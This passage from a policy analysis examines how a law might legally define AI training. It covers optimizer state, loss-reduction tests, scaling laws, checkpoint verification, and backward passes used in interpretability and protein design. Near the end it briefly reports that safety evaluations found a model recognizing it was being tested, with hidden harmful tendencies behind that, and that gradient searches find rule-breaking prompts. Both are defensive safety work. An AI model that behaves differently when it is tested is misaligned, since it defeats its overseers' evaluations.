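After the first Adam step in the toy model, the weight is 2.01 and the computer holds −0.9, 0.081 and a step count. Suppose the next example has an input of 1 and a target of 2.91. The output is 2.01, so the error is −0.9 and the gradient is also −0.9, a tenth of the previous one. The second step goes as follows:

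- average gradient: 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.9
- average squared gradient: 0.999 × 0.081 + 0.001 × 0.81 ≈ 0.0817
- both averages, corrected for the starting zeros: −0.9 / 0.19 ≈ −4.74 and 0.0817 / 0.001999 ≈ 40.9
- size of the move: 0.01 × 4.74 / √40.9 ≈ 0.0074

The weight moves to about 2.0174. If the program had lost the stored numbers, Adam would have started again from zero and moved the weight by the full 0.01, however small the gradient was. Developers therefore save the averages with the weights in checkpoints, snapshots that let them resume a run after a crash. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) explains that two models with identical weights but different Adam averages will learn differently from then on.

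### The memory for 70 billion weights

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted what a chip has to hold when a developer trains with Adam in mixed precision. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, which are fast, while the updates use 32-bit numbers, which are precise enough to record small changes. For a model with 70 billion weights, their count gives:

| Stored during training | Bytes per weight | Total |
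|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| All of these | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Rajbhandari and colleagues include the 32-bit copy of the weights in the optimizer state, which brings the state to 840 GB. A legal definition has to specify whether the copy counts, and leaving it out is simpler because a program can also hold 32-bit weights for inference. Training also needs memory for the intermediate values from the forward pass. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens, these take about 60 GB, or about 8 GB if the program discards most and recomputes them later.

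Inference needs the 140 GB of weights and a conversation cache, which holds the attention keys and values of every token so far. One common design, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses as a baseline, has eight sets of keys and values per layer. Each key and each value contains 128 16-bit numbers, so the cache takes 4,096 bytes per token per layer. In a model with 80 layers, a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes about 42 GB, and 13 such conversations at once take nearly as much memory as Adam's averages.

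Total memory use is therefore a poor legal test. But the cache grows as text arrives and the program can delete it when the conversation ends, while the averages have a fixed size and change at every update. An inspector might be able to see that difference. Developers are also shrinking the cache. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says its V4 models' cache is about 2% of the baseline for texts of a million tokens.

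The averages don't all have to be in one place either. Rajbhandari and colleagues' method divides them among the chips, so each of 64 chips would hold 8.75 GB of the 560 GB. According to *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), later versions can move training data from the graphics chips to the host computer's ordinary memory or to solid-state drives. A test for a large store of averages on a single chip would miss both arrangements.

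### Smaller averages

The easiest way to save memory is to store each average with fewer bits. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that 16-bit storage halves the optimizer state without slowing training. With fewer bits, an average can get stuck. If a program can store only multiples of 0.01, an average of 0.08 that should rise to 0.083 is rounded back to 0.08, and the increase is lost every time. The remedy is to round at random, so that 0.083 becomes 0.09 three times in ten and 0.08 otherwise, and to reset the averages occasionally. In a run of 120,000 steps on a model with a billion weights, these changes improved the final loss with both 16-bit and 8-bit storage.

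According to *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025), 8-bit Adam, from 2021, cuts optimizer memory to about a quarter while keeping training stable. For 70 billion weights, the averages would take 140 GB instead of 560 GB. *FlashOptim* (2026) describes a related method that reduced optimizer memory by 60% in fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights, with no practical loss of speed.

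*BReD* (2026) stores optimizer state in as few as 4 bits per value. Its savings of 78.9% to 86.0% would reduce the example's 560 GB to between 78 and 118 GB, but training ran 5.1% to 16.0% slower. In a long run on a model with 120 million weights, the loss stayed close to that of full-precision storage, though the model in the example is several hundred times larger.

These methods still keep two numbers for every weight, only shorter ones, so a legal test should count numbers instead of bytes. Other methods keep fewer numbers:

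- *AdamPM* (2026) leaves the first average alone and pools the second, so that a group of weights shares one value. With groups of 16, the state for 70 billion weights would hold about 74 billion numbers instead of 140 billion. The paper reports no loss of model performance.
- Adafactor replaces the second average with one number for each row and one for each column of a weight matrix. A matrix of 8,000 by 8,000 has 64 million weights but needs only 16,000 of these numbers. According to *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), Adafactor is widely used for large language models. A developer can run it with or without the first average.
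- GaLore compresses each gradient matrix into a smaller one, keeps Adam's averages for the smaller matrix, and expands the result to update all the weights. If it compressed the 8,000-by-8,000 matrix to 8,000 by 1,000, each average would be an eighth of its usual size.

Compressing gradients in this way can lose some quality. *Taming Momentum* (2026) attributes this to errors that build up because the program cannot update its choice of compression instantly. The paper's method, LoRA-Pre, stores an average as the product of two thin matrices. With a thickness of 100, this reduces the 64 million numbers to 1.6 million, or 2.5%.

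None of these experiments trained a model close to the size of a leading commercial one, so they do not show how much quality a frontier developer would lose. A developer who wanted to avoid the test might accept a somewhat worse model, especially if the alternative was a ban.

### Muon in frontier-scale runs

Muon is the optimizer that has changed large-scale practice. It keeps one running sum of past gradients (momentum) and, unlike Adam, no second average. Before each update, it adjusts the momentum matrix so that a few directions don't dominate the change. The momentum matrix is the same size as the weight matrix, as *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* (2026) notes. For 70 billion weights at 32 bits, the momentum takes about 280 GB, half of what Adam needs.

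Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training computation for comparable performance. They used it to train a 16-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company where most of them worked, then trained a far larger model with a variant of Muon. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), that model has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion process each token, and its first training run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. That run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the European Commission's formula, using the 32 billion active weights, which is three times the threshold for the general ban that Scher and colleagues propose.

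Other developers have since adopted Muon. DeepSeek used it for most parts of its V4 models and kept AdamW for a few, including the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) describes Muon as the main optimizer in the open frontier mixture-of-experts models since 2025 with public training recipes. Moonshot's newer K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Kimi (2026), and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists its optimizer as a version of Muon.

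Muon isn't yet a simple replacement for Adam. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to favorable circumstances, including a model made mostly of small matrices and software that happened to store the optimizer state conveniently. *DMuon* (2026) reports software that brings Muon's time per step to within 2% of AdamW's on average, which removes one obstacle. A 2026 Stanford survey, cited in *AdamPM*, still describes Adam as the robust default for training language models from scratch.

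Defining optimizer state as "two running averages per weight" would have excluded some of the largest open models within about a year. Muon also reduces the computation that training needs, which affects thresholds. A run that takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with AdamW might take about 8 × 10²³ with Muon, below the treaty's 10²⁴ limit.

### Training with no state

Plain gradient descent, which keeps no optimizer state between steps, is rarely used for large language models because its ability to train them is limited (*SWAN*, 2024).

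LOMO, a fine-tuning method, reduces memory use further by combining plain gradient descent with the backward pass. It updates each layer as soon as it has that layer's gradient, then deletes the gradient. For a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers of equal size, it would hold 140 GB of weights and less than 2 GB of gradients at any time, along with the intermediate values. Its memory use is therefore hard to distinguish from that of inference with a few conversations. LOMO still runs a backward pass, so a backward-pass test would cover it, but an optimizer-state test would not.

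*SWAN* proposes a stateless optimizer for language models that rescales the current gradient matrix before the update, using nothing from earlier steps. *Gradient Multi-Normalization for Stateless and Scalable LLM Training* (2025) argues that this takes too much computation for large models and proposes a different rescaling. By its formula, m²(n + m), SWAN's rescaling takes about 10¹² operations per step for an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix, before constants. If each step covers 500,000 tokens, the forward and backward passes through the same matrix take about 200 times as many, so the extra work matters most when batches are small. Moonshot and DeepSeek keep momentum in their largest published runs, which suggests that stateless methods have not yet replaced momentum at that scale.

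Schedule-free optimizers belong with Adam in the amount of state they keep. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes the main one as an adaptation of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule, which is a plan for reducing the step size over the run. This optimizer stores about as many numbers as AdamW. A developer using it does not have to decide the run's length in advance, which weakens one reason to expect an accurate declaration of computation before training starts.

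Forward-only methods such as MeZO can also train without optimizer state, so the best-known way around a backward-pass test can get around an optimizer-state test too.

### A legal wording and its results

A usable rule could read: *An activity is presumed to be training if a computer keeps, from one update of a model's weights to the next, numbers calculated from gradients or estimates of gradients, and there are at least a tenth as many of these numbers as weights being updated.*

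The rule counts numbers wherever the developer stores them, so moving them to a drive or storing them in 4 bits does not change the count. The words "from one update … to the next" exclude gradient accumulation, because the program clears the accumulated total after each update. They still cover a developer who resets the averages every hundred steps. The one-tenth threshold is a judgment, and it excludes small records such as a log of the gradient's overall size.

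| Case | Gradient-derived numbers kept per updated weight | Presumed to be training |
|---|---|---|
| Adam or AdamW, at 32, 8 or 4 bits | 2 | yes |
| *AdamPM* with groups of 16 | 1.06 | yes |
| Muon | about 1 | yes |
| GaLore, with averages an eighth of full size | 0.25 | yes |
| LoRA-Pre with one average and a thickness of 100 | 0.025 | no |
| Adafactor without the first average | 0.0003 | no |
| Plain gradient descent, LOMO, *SWAN*, MeZO | 0 | no |
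| Training a small adapter with Adam | 2 | yes |
| *Titans* memory module reading a document | about 1 | yes |
| Optimizing an input with Adam | no weights updated | no |
| Inference with a long conversation | no weights updated | no |

The adapter is on the list because a rule that compared the averages with the whole model would not cover it. An adapter of 200 million weights has only 400 million averages, far fewer than a tenth of the model's 70 billion weights. Comparing the averages with the weights being updated would cover the adapter, but it would also cover the memory module that learns while reading, so the rule would need the exemption for small updates that the software resets.

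Optimizer state also appears when nobody is training a model. Kingma and Ba designed Adam to adjust any list of numbers, and researchers also use such optimizers to search for an input that produces a particular output. Each average is then the size of the input. If the input is 100 positions of 8,192 numbers each, two 32-bit averages take about 6.6 MB, roughly 1/85,000 of the 560 GB for the weights. The rule excludes this case because no weight changes, and an inspector could usually exclude it by size alone. Prompt tuning is still a doubtful case.

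Lowering the fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would cover LoRA-Pre but not Adafactor without its first average, and no fraction would cover plain gradient descent. A drafter could instead use the broader definition in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), under which a learner has memory if its next update depends on more than the current weights and examples. The order in which the program draws its examples counts as memory under that definition, so plain gradient descent would often qualify. But the test would then depend on a bookkeeping detail that a developer could change without affecting the model.

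One advantage of the rule is that developers choose an optimizer before training starts, so they can declare it in advance. But the rule's fidelity is low because the averages help produce a capable model without being part of it.

### After the run

A finished model does not contain the averages. A developer can publish the 140 GB of weights and delete the rest. Developers rarely include the optimizer state when they release open models, according to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024).

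Deleting the state partway through a run does little harm either. In that paper, researchers trained a model of 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens, then continued on 40 billion tokens of new text, once with the old averages and once without. The two runs differed at first but reached similar losses. With the decay rates they used, 0.9 and 0.95, less than 1% of the starting averages remains after 100 steps. With Adam's default of 0.999 for the second average, about 90% would remain, so the result depends on the decay rates.

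Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), researchers edited a model with 31 million weights and left half its layers with out-of-date averages. The final perplexity, about 23.9, was only 0.056 worse. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023), regularly resetting Adam's averages improved agents trained by reinforcement learning, and resetting both averages worked best. An operator could therefore clear the averages before an inspection and restart afterward with little harm to training.

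A checkpoint that still contains the averages is much better evidence, because ordinary inference neither uses nor produces them. For 70 billion weights trained with Adam, such a checkpoint would take about 840 GB with 32-bit weights, six times the size of the published model.

An inspector can check a series of checkpoints by repeating part of the run. The inspector loads one checkpoint with its averages, runs the declared steps on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes doing this for randomly chosen pairs of checkpoints. The inspector must also read the code, because a dishonest developer could submit "training" code that copies the expected weights out of the supposed data.

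Two recent schemes include the optimizer state in the training record. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the developer records weights and optimizer states at intervals, and the verifier recomputes the training between them. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the saved states before learning which intervals the auditors will check, and cannot alter those states afterward without detection. A law could require developers to keep such records for declared runs and treat missing records as a breach.

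A missing checkpoint proves nothing by itself. *Unlearning at Scale* makes a related point about data, that a model's final weights cannot prove that a developer never trained on a particular text. Someone hiding a run would keep few records, but an outside observer might be able to detect many chips stopping together to save a checkpoint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that a developer could probably disguise such synchronized changes with only a small loss of performance.

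## Experiments: whether falling loss tracks growing capability

Developers can train without a backward pass or optimizer state, because both belong to particular training methods. A legal test based on loss reduction depends only on the result. It would treat Adam, Muon and evolution strategies alike, and an operator could not escape it by deleting the optimizer's running averages before an inspection. Its value depends on whether a model can do more once its loss has fallen.

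No law or draft treaty examined earlier defines training this way, and nobody appears to have published a proposal to do so. The nearest precedent is a company policy that uses loss to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. The wording here is therefore a construction: *An activity is training if it changes a model's stored weights and leaves its loss on the reference data at least X lower than at the start.*

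### Net reduction and the sum of decreases

Suppose an inspector measures a model's loss on the same reference text six times during a run and records 2.50, 2.44, 2.47, 2.41, 2.45 and 2.40. There are two ways to total the improvement:

- The net reduction is the first reading minus the last: 2.50 − 2.40 = 0.10.
- The sum of decreases adds up every fall and ignores every rise: 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.17.

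The sum of the decreases is larger because the loss sometimes rises between readings. It also depends on how often the inspector reads the loss, and would be 0.10 without the second and fourth readings. A run whose loss alternates between 2.40 and 2.43 makes no progress, but over 10,000 readings its decreases add up to about 150.

A rule should therefore use the net reduction in loss, which requires only two measurements. The drafter has to specify when the activity starts, or a developer could split a run that lowers the loss by 0.10 into two that each lower it by 0.05. Measuring the reduction in every run against a registered version of the model would prevent this.

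A test based on net loss reduction correctly excludes some harmless operations. Evaluation leaves the loss unchanged, and rounding the weights usually raises it a little. But averaging the weights of two models can lower the loss, so the test might count this as training even though no training step took place.

### How much computation a unit of loss takes

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of many models in order to predict the loss of larger ones. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when developers choose the best model size for each budget, the loss L depends on the training computation C roughly as

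L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.05

with C in FLOP and L in nats per token. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computation.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Loss by the formula | Fall from the row above | Extra computation for that fall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.096 | | |
| 10²³ | 1.868 | 0.228 | 9 × 10²² |
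| 10²⁴ | 1.665 | 0.203 | 9 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁵ | 1.484 | 0.181 | 9 × 10²⁴ |

The same reduction in loss therefore takes far more computation for a developer who has already used more. By this formula, a developer at 10²² FLOP needs another 6.4 × 10²² to lower the loss by 0.2, while a developer at 10²⁵ needs another 1.7 × 10²⁶, about 2,700 times as much. These figures are extrapolated far beyond the study's data, since its largest model had 1.5 billion weights. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the curve to flatten eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero.

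Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that limit into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights, and the third is the penalty for too little training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives their constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

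Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss under the formula is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. If that is right, further training on similar text could not lower the loss by more than 0.25.

That limit makes it hard to choose X. An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. The forward-only run by Ma and colleagues stalled near 8.5, so it lowered the loss by more than 2 from that level, although the result was useless. If X were 0.3, that run would count as training, but a run that took Chinchilla to perfect prediction would not.

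Later researchers have kept revising the curve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly every study that omits the floor E gets an exponent of about 0.05. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that omitting E leads to badly underestimated exponents, and that Hoffmann's formula fits poorly compared with standard machine-learning methods. *Skaling* (2026) attributes some of the errors to treating model size and data as independent, and adds one exponent to link them.

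*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that Hoffmann's formula gets worse at predicting large runs from small ones as the gap in computation grows. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that the Kaplan and Hoffmann curves have similar slopes between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP but diverge strongly outside that range. Scher and colleagues would start requiring approval at 10²², so the curves disagree for the runs their treaty would control.

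### Where loss is a good guide

Chinchilla is also good evidence for a loss test. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same computation as Chinchilla. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 0.06 lower, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it did better on a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, which was more than 7% better than Gopher. Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to large differences in ability, at least between models trained in similar ways.

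The choice of reference text may also matter less than one would expect. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and then measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and other collections. Loss on the unfamiliar text was higher by a roughly constant amount and otherwise fell in step with loss on web pages. A constant difference cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. If a model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 on web pages and is 0.3 higher on books both times, the reduction is 0.1 on either text.

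Loss can predict how much a model will gain from later training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned chess from human games, then from written reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning. Loss after the first stage predicted the score after reinforcement learning. Models trained on more games also gained more from the same increase in reinforcement learning. A similar pattern appeared in a language model with a billion weights trained on mathematical text. As total computation grew, however, the best plan gave a larger share to reinforcement learning, the stage in which loss on ordinary text is least informative.

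### Where loss and capability part

Lower loss does not always lead to better answers, even in ordinary training. Heim and Koessler cite tasks on which models got worse as they grew, though scores on some of these tasks recovered with further growth. They also point out that abilities can appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, because many tests give credit only for an exactly right answer.

A ten-step calculation illustrates the jump. The model must get every step right, and the loss on each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token.

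| Probability of getting each step right | Fall in loss per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.18 | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| 90% to 95% | 0.05 | 35% to 60% |

The larger fall in loss barely changes the score, while the smaller one takes the model from usually failing to usually succeeding. No fixed value of X would be sensible for both.

A bigger problem arises when developers train a model to do something other than predict ordinary text. Suppose that on web pages a question is followed by an answer 40% of the time and by another question 60% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has the lowest possible loss, about 0.67. If a developer then trains it to answer 99% of the time, its loss on the web pages rises to about 2.77. Under a test based on that loss, the model would count as worse, even though it has become much more useful as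 an assistant.

In 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. If both models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, Hoffmann's formula would put the smaller model's loss about 0.26 higher before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also lowered scores on some standard language tests, but OpenAI reduced the drop by mixing in more training on ordinary text.

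Reinforcement learning for reasoning widens the gap between loss reduction and capability gain. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, rewarded their 14-billion-weight model only for its answers to mathematics problems, not for predicting text. Developers rarely publish a model's loss on ordinary text before and after such training, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the loss rose or fell. Established scaling laws are little help because they relate performance to the computation in the first large training run, not to later fine-tuning.

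Adding solved problems to the reference data would only partly fix the test. In the number puzzle from earlier, (5 + 7) × 3 and 3 × (5 + 7) both make 36. If the reference data contains the first expression and the model has learned to write the second 99% of the time, its loss at the point where the two differ is at least 4.6, even though its answer is right.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that standard measurements of a pretrained model are not enough to predict what later training will achieve. It proposes measuring whether the model can already perform the individual steps of a problem and how often it produces a complete solution. A model that can perform the steps but rarely combines them can gain a lot from reinforcement learning, and its average loss over a large text collection would not show this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*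 (2026) reports that the gap between pretrained and fully trained models depends on the task. The best scores after later training rise consistently with computation, while the scores of pretrained models from different families often do not.

Loss and capability can also change at different times. Small networks learning arithmetic sometimes memorize their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learn the general rule, which researchers call delayed generalization or grokking. Suppose the loss on unseen examples starts at 4.6, rises to 9 while the network memorizes, and ends at 0.1. A developer who stopped at 9 could declare that no training had occurred. If the reference data were the training examples instead, nearly all the fall in loss would come before the network could solve new problems.

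Narrow fine-tuning for a dangerous skill is the most serious gap in the test, because the average loss may not reflect it. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing. Suppose 66,000 tokens of such a set (0.01%) concern a dangerous subject, and fine-tuning halves the loss on them from 2 to 1. This lowers the average loss by 0.0001. If the same fine-tuning raises the loss on all the other tokens by only 0.001, the average rises, and the activity is not training under the test.

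A fall in loss is therefore useful evidence that somebody has trained a model, but the absence of a fall proves very little. A drafter could include a presumption that an activity is training if the loss falls by more than X, with no presumption either way if it does not.

### Effective compute in a company's policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has come closest to using a loss test in practice. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), it promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computation that would have produced the same model without any improvement in technique. If better methods let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP match a model that would once have taken 4 × 10²⁴, the effective compute is 4 × 10²⁴. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute by tracking the growth of capabilities, for example through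 loss on a test set.

Converting a fall in loss into the equivalent increase in computation deals with the problem of unequal effort, since a fourfold increase is the same step for small and large models. However, the conversion depends on a scaling law. Kaplan's formula predicts that four times the computation lowers the loss by 6.7%. Hoffmann's predicts a fall of only 2.4% if Chinchilla's computation is quadrupled by doubling both its weights and its data. A 2.4% fall would therefore count as a fourfold increase under Hoffmann's formula and a 1.6-fold increase under Kaplan's. A statute would have to specify the scaling law and provide for replacing it.

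Anthropic's 2023 policy also required tests every three months, regardless of changes in loss, to cover fine-tuning and other later improvements. It counted a model as dangerous if later training at less than 1% of the total training cost could give it a dangerous ability. So Anthropic was already treating cheap fine-tuning as a risk that a measure based on the first large training run could miss.

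In the later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mix of data related to the risks, such as coding and science, but called the right method "an open research question". Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work also triggered a full assessment. Anthropic used a fixed interval because it had no metric for such improvements. If a new model in pretraining reached the effective compute of one that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause the run until that security was in place.

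The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a separate risk analysis when the company releases a model it determines to be "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. That wording leaves more to the company's judgment than a fourfold trigger does. The policy still uses a similar quantity to describe the pace of progress. In its example, tripling both computation and efficiency gives a ninefold "effective scaleup", and doubling that pace would give an 81-fold scaleup in the same period.

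The company that committed to these policies did its own measuring, whereas an inspector would be dealing with a developer who may have a reason to get the measurement wrong.

### Who holds the reference data

If the developer has the reference text, it can train the model on it, deliberately or because the text is already on the web. The model then memorizes passages, and its loss on that text falls without a matching gain in ability. The regulator could keep the text secret, or collect new text after the developer has handed over the model. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on different texts moves in step, which suggests that an inspector could use fresh text each time, provided the old and new versions of the model are tested on the same text.

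Measuring loss takes little computation. For a model with 70 billion weights and 660 million tokens of text, the forward passes take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1% of the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. The inspector needs the probability that the model gives to every token, not only the model's answers, so the developer would have to provide the weights or run the test under supervision.

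A developer can easily hide an improvement from a test that measures loss. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, and these probabilities are accurate, so its loss is about 0.33. The developer can add a single number, known as a temperature, that flattens the probabilities to about 63% and 37%. The loss rises to 0.51, but the model still ranks the tokens in the same order, and removing the number restores the original model. An inspector could counter this by trying a range of temperatures and recording the lowest loss, but a developer with access to the weights could find less obvious ways to spoil predictions on ordinary text.

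In an April 2024 article that preceded his paper with Koessler, Heim compared several measures that regulators might use. He rated pretraining loss as highly difficult to circumvent, the same as training computation. That rating is reasonable if the model has to perform well while regulators are measuring it, but less convincing if the developer can make the loss worse for the inspection and better afterward. Heim rated loss below computation for ease of measurement and outside verification, and noted that a developer does not know the loss before training.

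A rule should also measure loss per byte rather than per token, because models divide text into tokens in different ways. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on how the text is divided. If one model splits a 100-byte passage into 25 tokens with a loss of 2 each, and another splits it into 20 tokens with a loss of 2.5 each, they predict the passage equally well, and both have a loss of 0.5 per byte.

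No such adjustment works across different kinds of data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits Hoffmann's formula to models trained on computer code and estimates a loss floor of about 0.22. For a model with a billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the fitted formula gives a loss of about 0.28 on code, while Hoffmann's constants give about 2.39 on ordinary text. An X of 0.3 would be a modest improvement for the text model but impossible for the code model, whose loss would have to fall below zero. A second formula in the same paper fits the data slightly better and has no floor.

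Scientific models differ even more. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports a floor of about 2.90 nats for a model of biological cells, so a perfect model of that data would have a higher loss than an ordinary chatbot has on text. For a model of particle collisions, *Predict before you train* (2026) could only narrow the floor to between 0 and about 0.2, because values across that range fitted the data almost equally well. A regulator would need separate reference data and a separate X for each kind of model, and would have to add another pair whenever developers started training on a new kind of data.

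## Current practice: backward passes that train nothing

Forward-only experiments showed that a backward-pass test would miss some training. The test would also classify a good deal of work as training even though it leaves the weights unchanged. For example, researchers run backward passes to explain a model's answers, look for its failures and design proteins.

### A gradient for the input

In the toy model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is the error times the input, −3 × 3 = −9. Its gradient with respect to the input is the error times the weight, −3 × 2 = −6.

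Training uses the weight's gradient, −9, to move the weight from 2 to 2.09. If you instead use the input's gradient, −6, with the same learning rate of 0.01, the input moves from 3 to 3.06. The output rises to 6.12 and the loss falls to about 4.15, but the weight stays at 2, so the next person who enters 3 still gets 6.

The two calculations share much of their work. In the model with two weights, the computer carried the error back through the last weight (−3 × 2 = −6) before it could find the earlier weight's gradient. That −6 is also the gradient for the value that passes between the two weights. Researchers call such intermediate values activations, and every ordinary training step computes their gradients.

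A program that needs only the gradients for inputs or activations can skip the multiplications that give gradients for weights. A backward pass usually takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. In a network's first layer, however, the two take the same amount, according to Epoch AI, a research institute, because there is no earlier layer to carry the error to. By the same reasoning, a backward pass that carries the error back but skips the weight gradients takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

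### Explaining an answer

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a model or its input contributed to the model's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, one of the best known of these methods. It corrects for a limitation of gradients, which measure only the effect of a small change.

Suppose a model's output is the square of its input. For an input of 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 18, twice the output. The integrated gradients method instead averages the gradient along the path from a neutral baseline, here 0, to the input. That average is 3, and multiplying it by the input gives 9, the full output. This match matters when people use the attributed amounts themselves, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data.

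A computer approximates the average by taking steps along the path, with a forward and a backward pass at each step. In this example, 10 evenly spaced steps ending at the input give 9.9, 20 give 9.45 and 50 give 9.18. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites the original finding that 20 to 300 steps approximate the average to within 5%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used only 10.

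Other methods examine a model's internal activations. In activation patching, a researcher compares two similar prompts, which might differ by only one name. The researcher replaces a single activation from the first prompt with its value from the second, then reruns the rest of the model. According to *AtP* (2024), a large model can have billions of places to test this way. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda stresses in *Attribution Patching* that the parameters stay fixed throughout.

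In the two-weight model, suppose the activation between the weights is 3 on one prompt and 4 on the other. Replacing the 3 with 4 raises the output from 6 to 8 and cuts the loss from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient, −6, by the change in activation, 1, and predicts a loss change of −6. The prediction is off by 2 because the loss curve bends. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) estimates this bend by differentiating a second time. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2, so a few exact reruns can remove most of it.

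Circuit tracing takes far more backward passes. In the Anthropic study *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of a language model with a transcoder, a second network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They then mapped how the features influence one another on a single prompt. About a hundred features are active at each token, and the program runs a backward pass from each one in turn.

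By default, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for this method, allows up to 7,500 features per prompt. Tracing a 75-token prompt could therefore take about 7,500 backward passes, whereas a training step takes one.

Anthropic's researchers also use gradients to audit models for safety. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they backpropagated from a model's last layer to its earlier activations and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. The averages let them translate an activation into a short list of words the model is disposed to say. In safety evaluations, they found internal signs that a model had recognized a test, and suppressing them sometimes revealed hidden harmful tendencies. A backward-pass test with no minimum size would put this work under the same rules as building a new model.

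### Changing the input instead of the model

Safety testers use input gradients to search for prompts that make a model break its rules, so the developer can fix the weakness before release. The search does not change the model's weights, although the developer may later train on the results.

Some image generators compute gradients in ordinary use. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, and at each step a backward pass through a second, frozen network computes how to change the picture to fit the request better. With 50 steps, one picture takes 50 backward passes. Other generators steer the picture with forward passes alone, so a backward-pass test could treat two services differently even if their users could not tell them apart.

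Protein designers work in a similar way. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) describes BindCraft, software that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. It starts with a random protein sequence and uses AlphaFold2, a network that predicts protein structures, to predict how the protein would fold and bind. A design loss measures how far the prediction is from what the designer wants. *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning* explains that BindCraft calculates the gradient of this loss with respect to the sequence, not the network's parameters, and changes the sequence step by step.

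According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, a second network then redesigns the parts of the protein that don't touch the target, and the software discards designs that fail further checks. The preprint, *BindCraft* (2025), reports that 10% to 100% of the designs worked in laboratory experiments, depending on the target.

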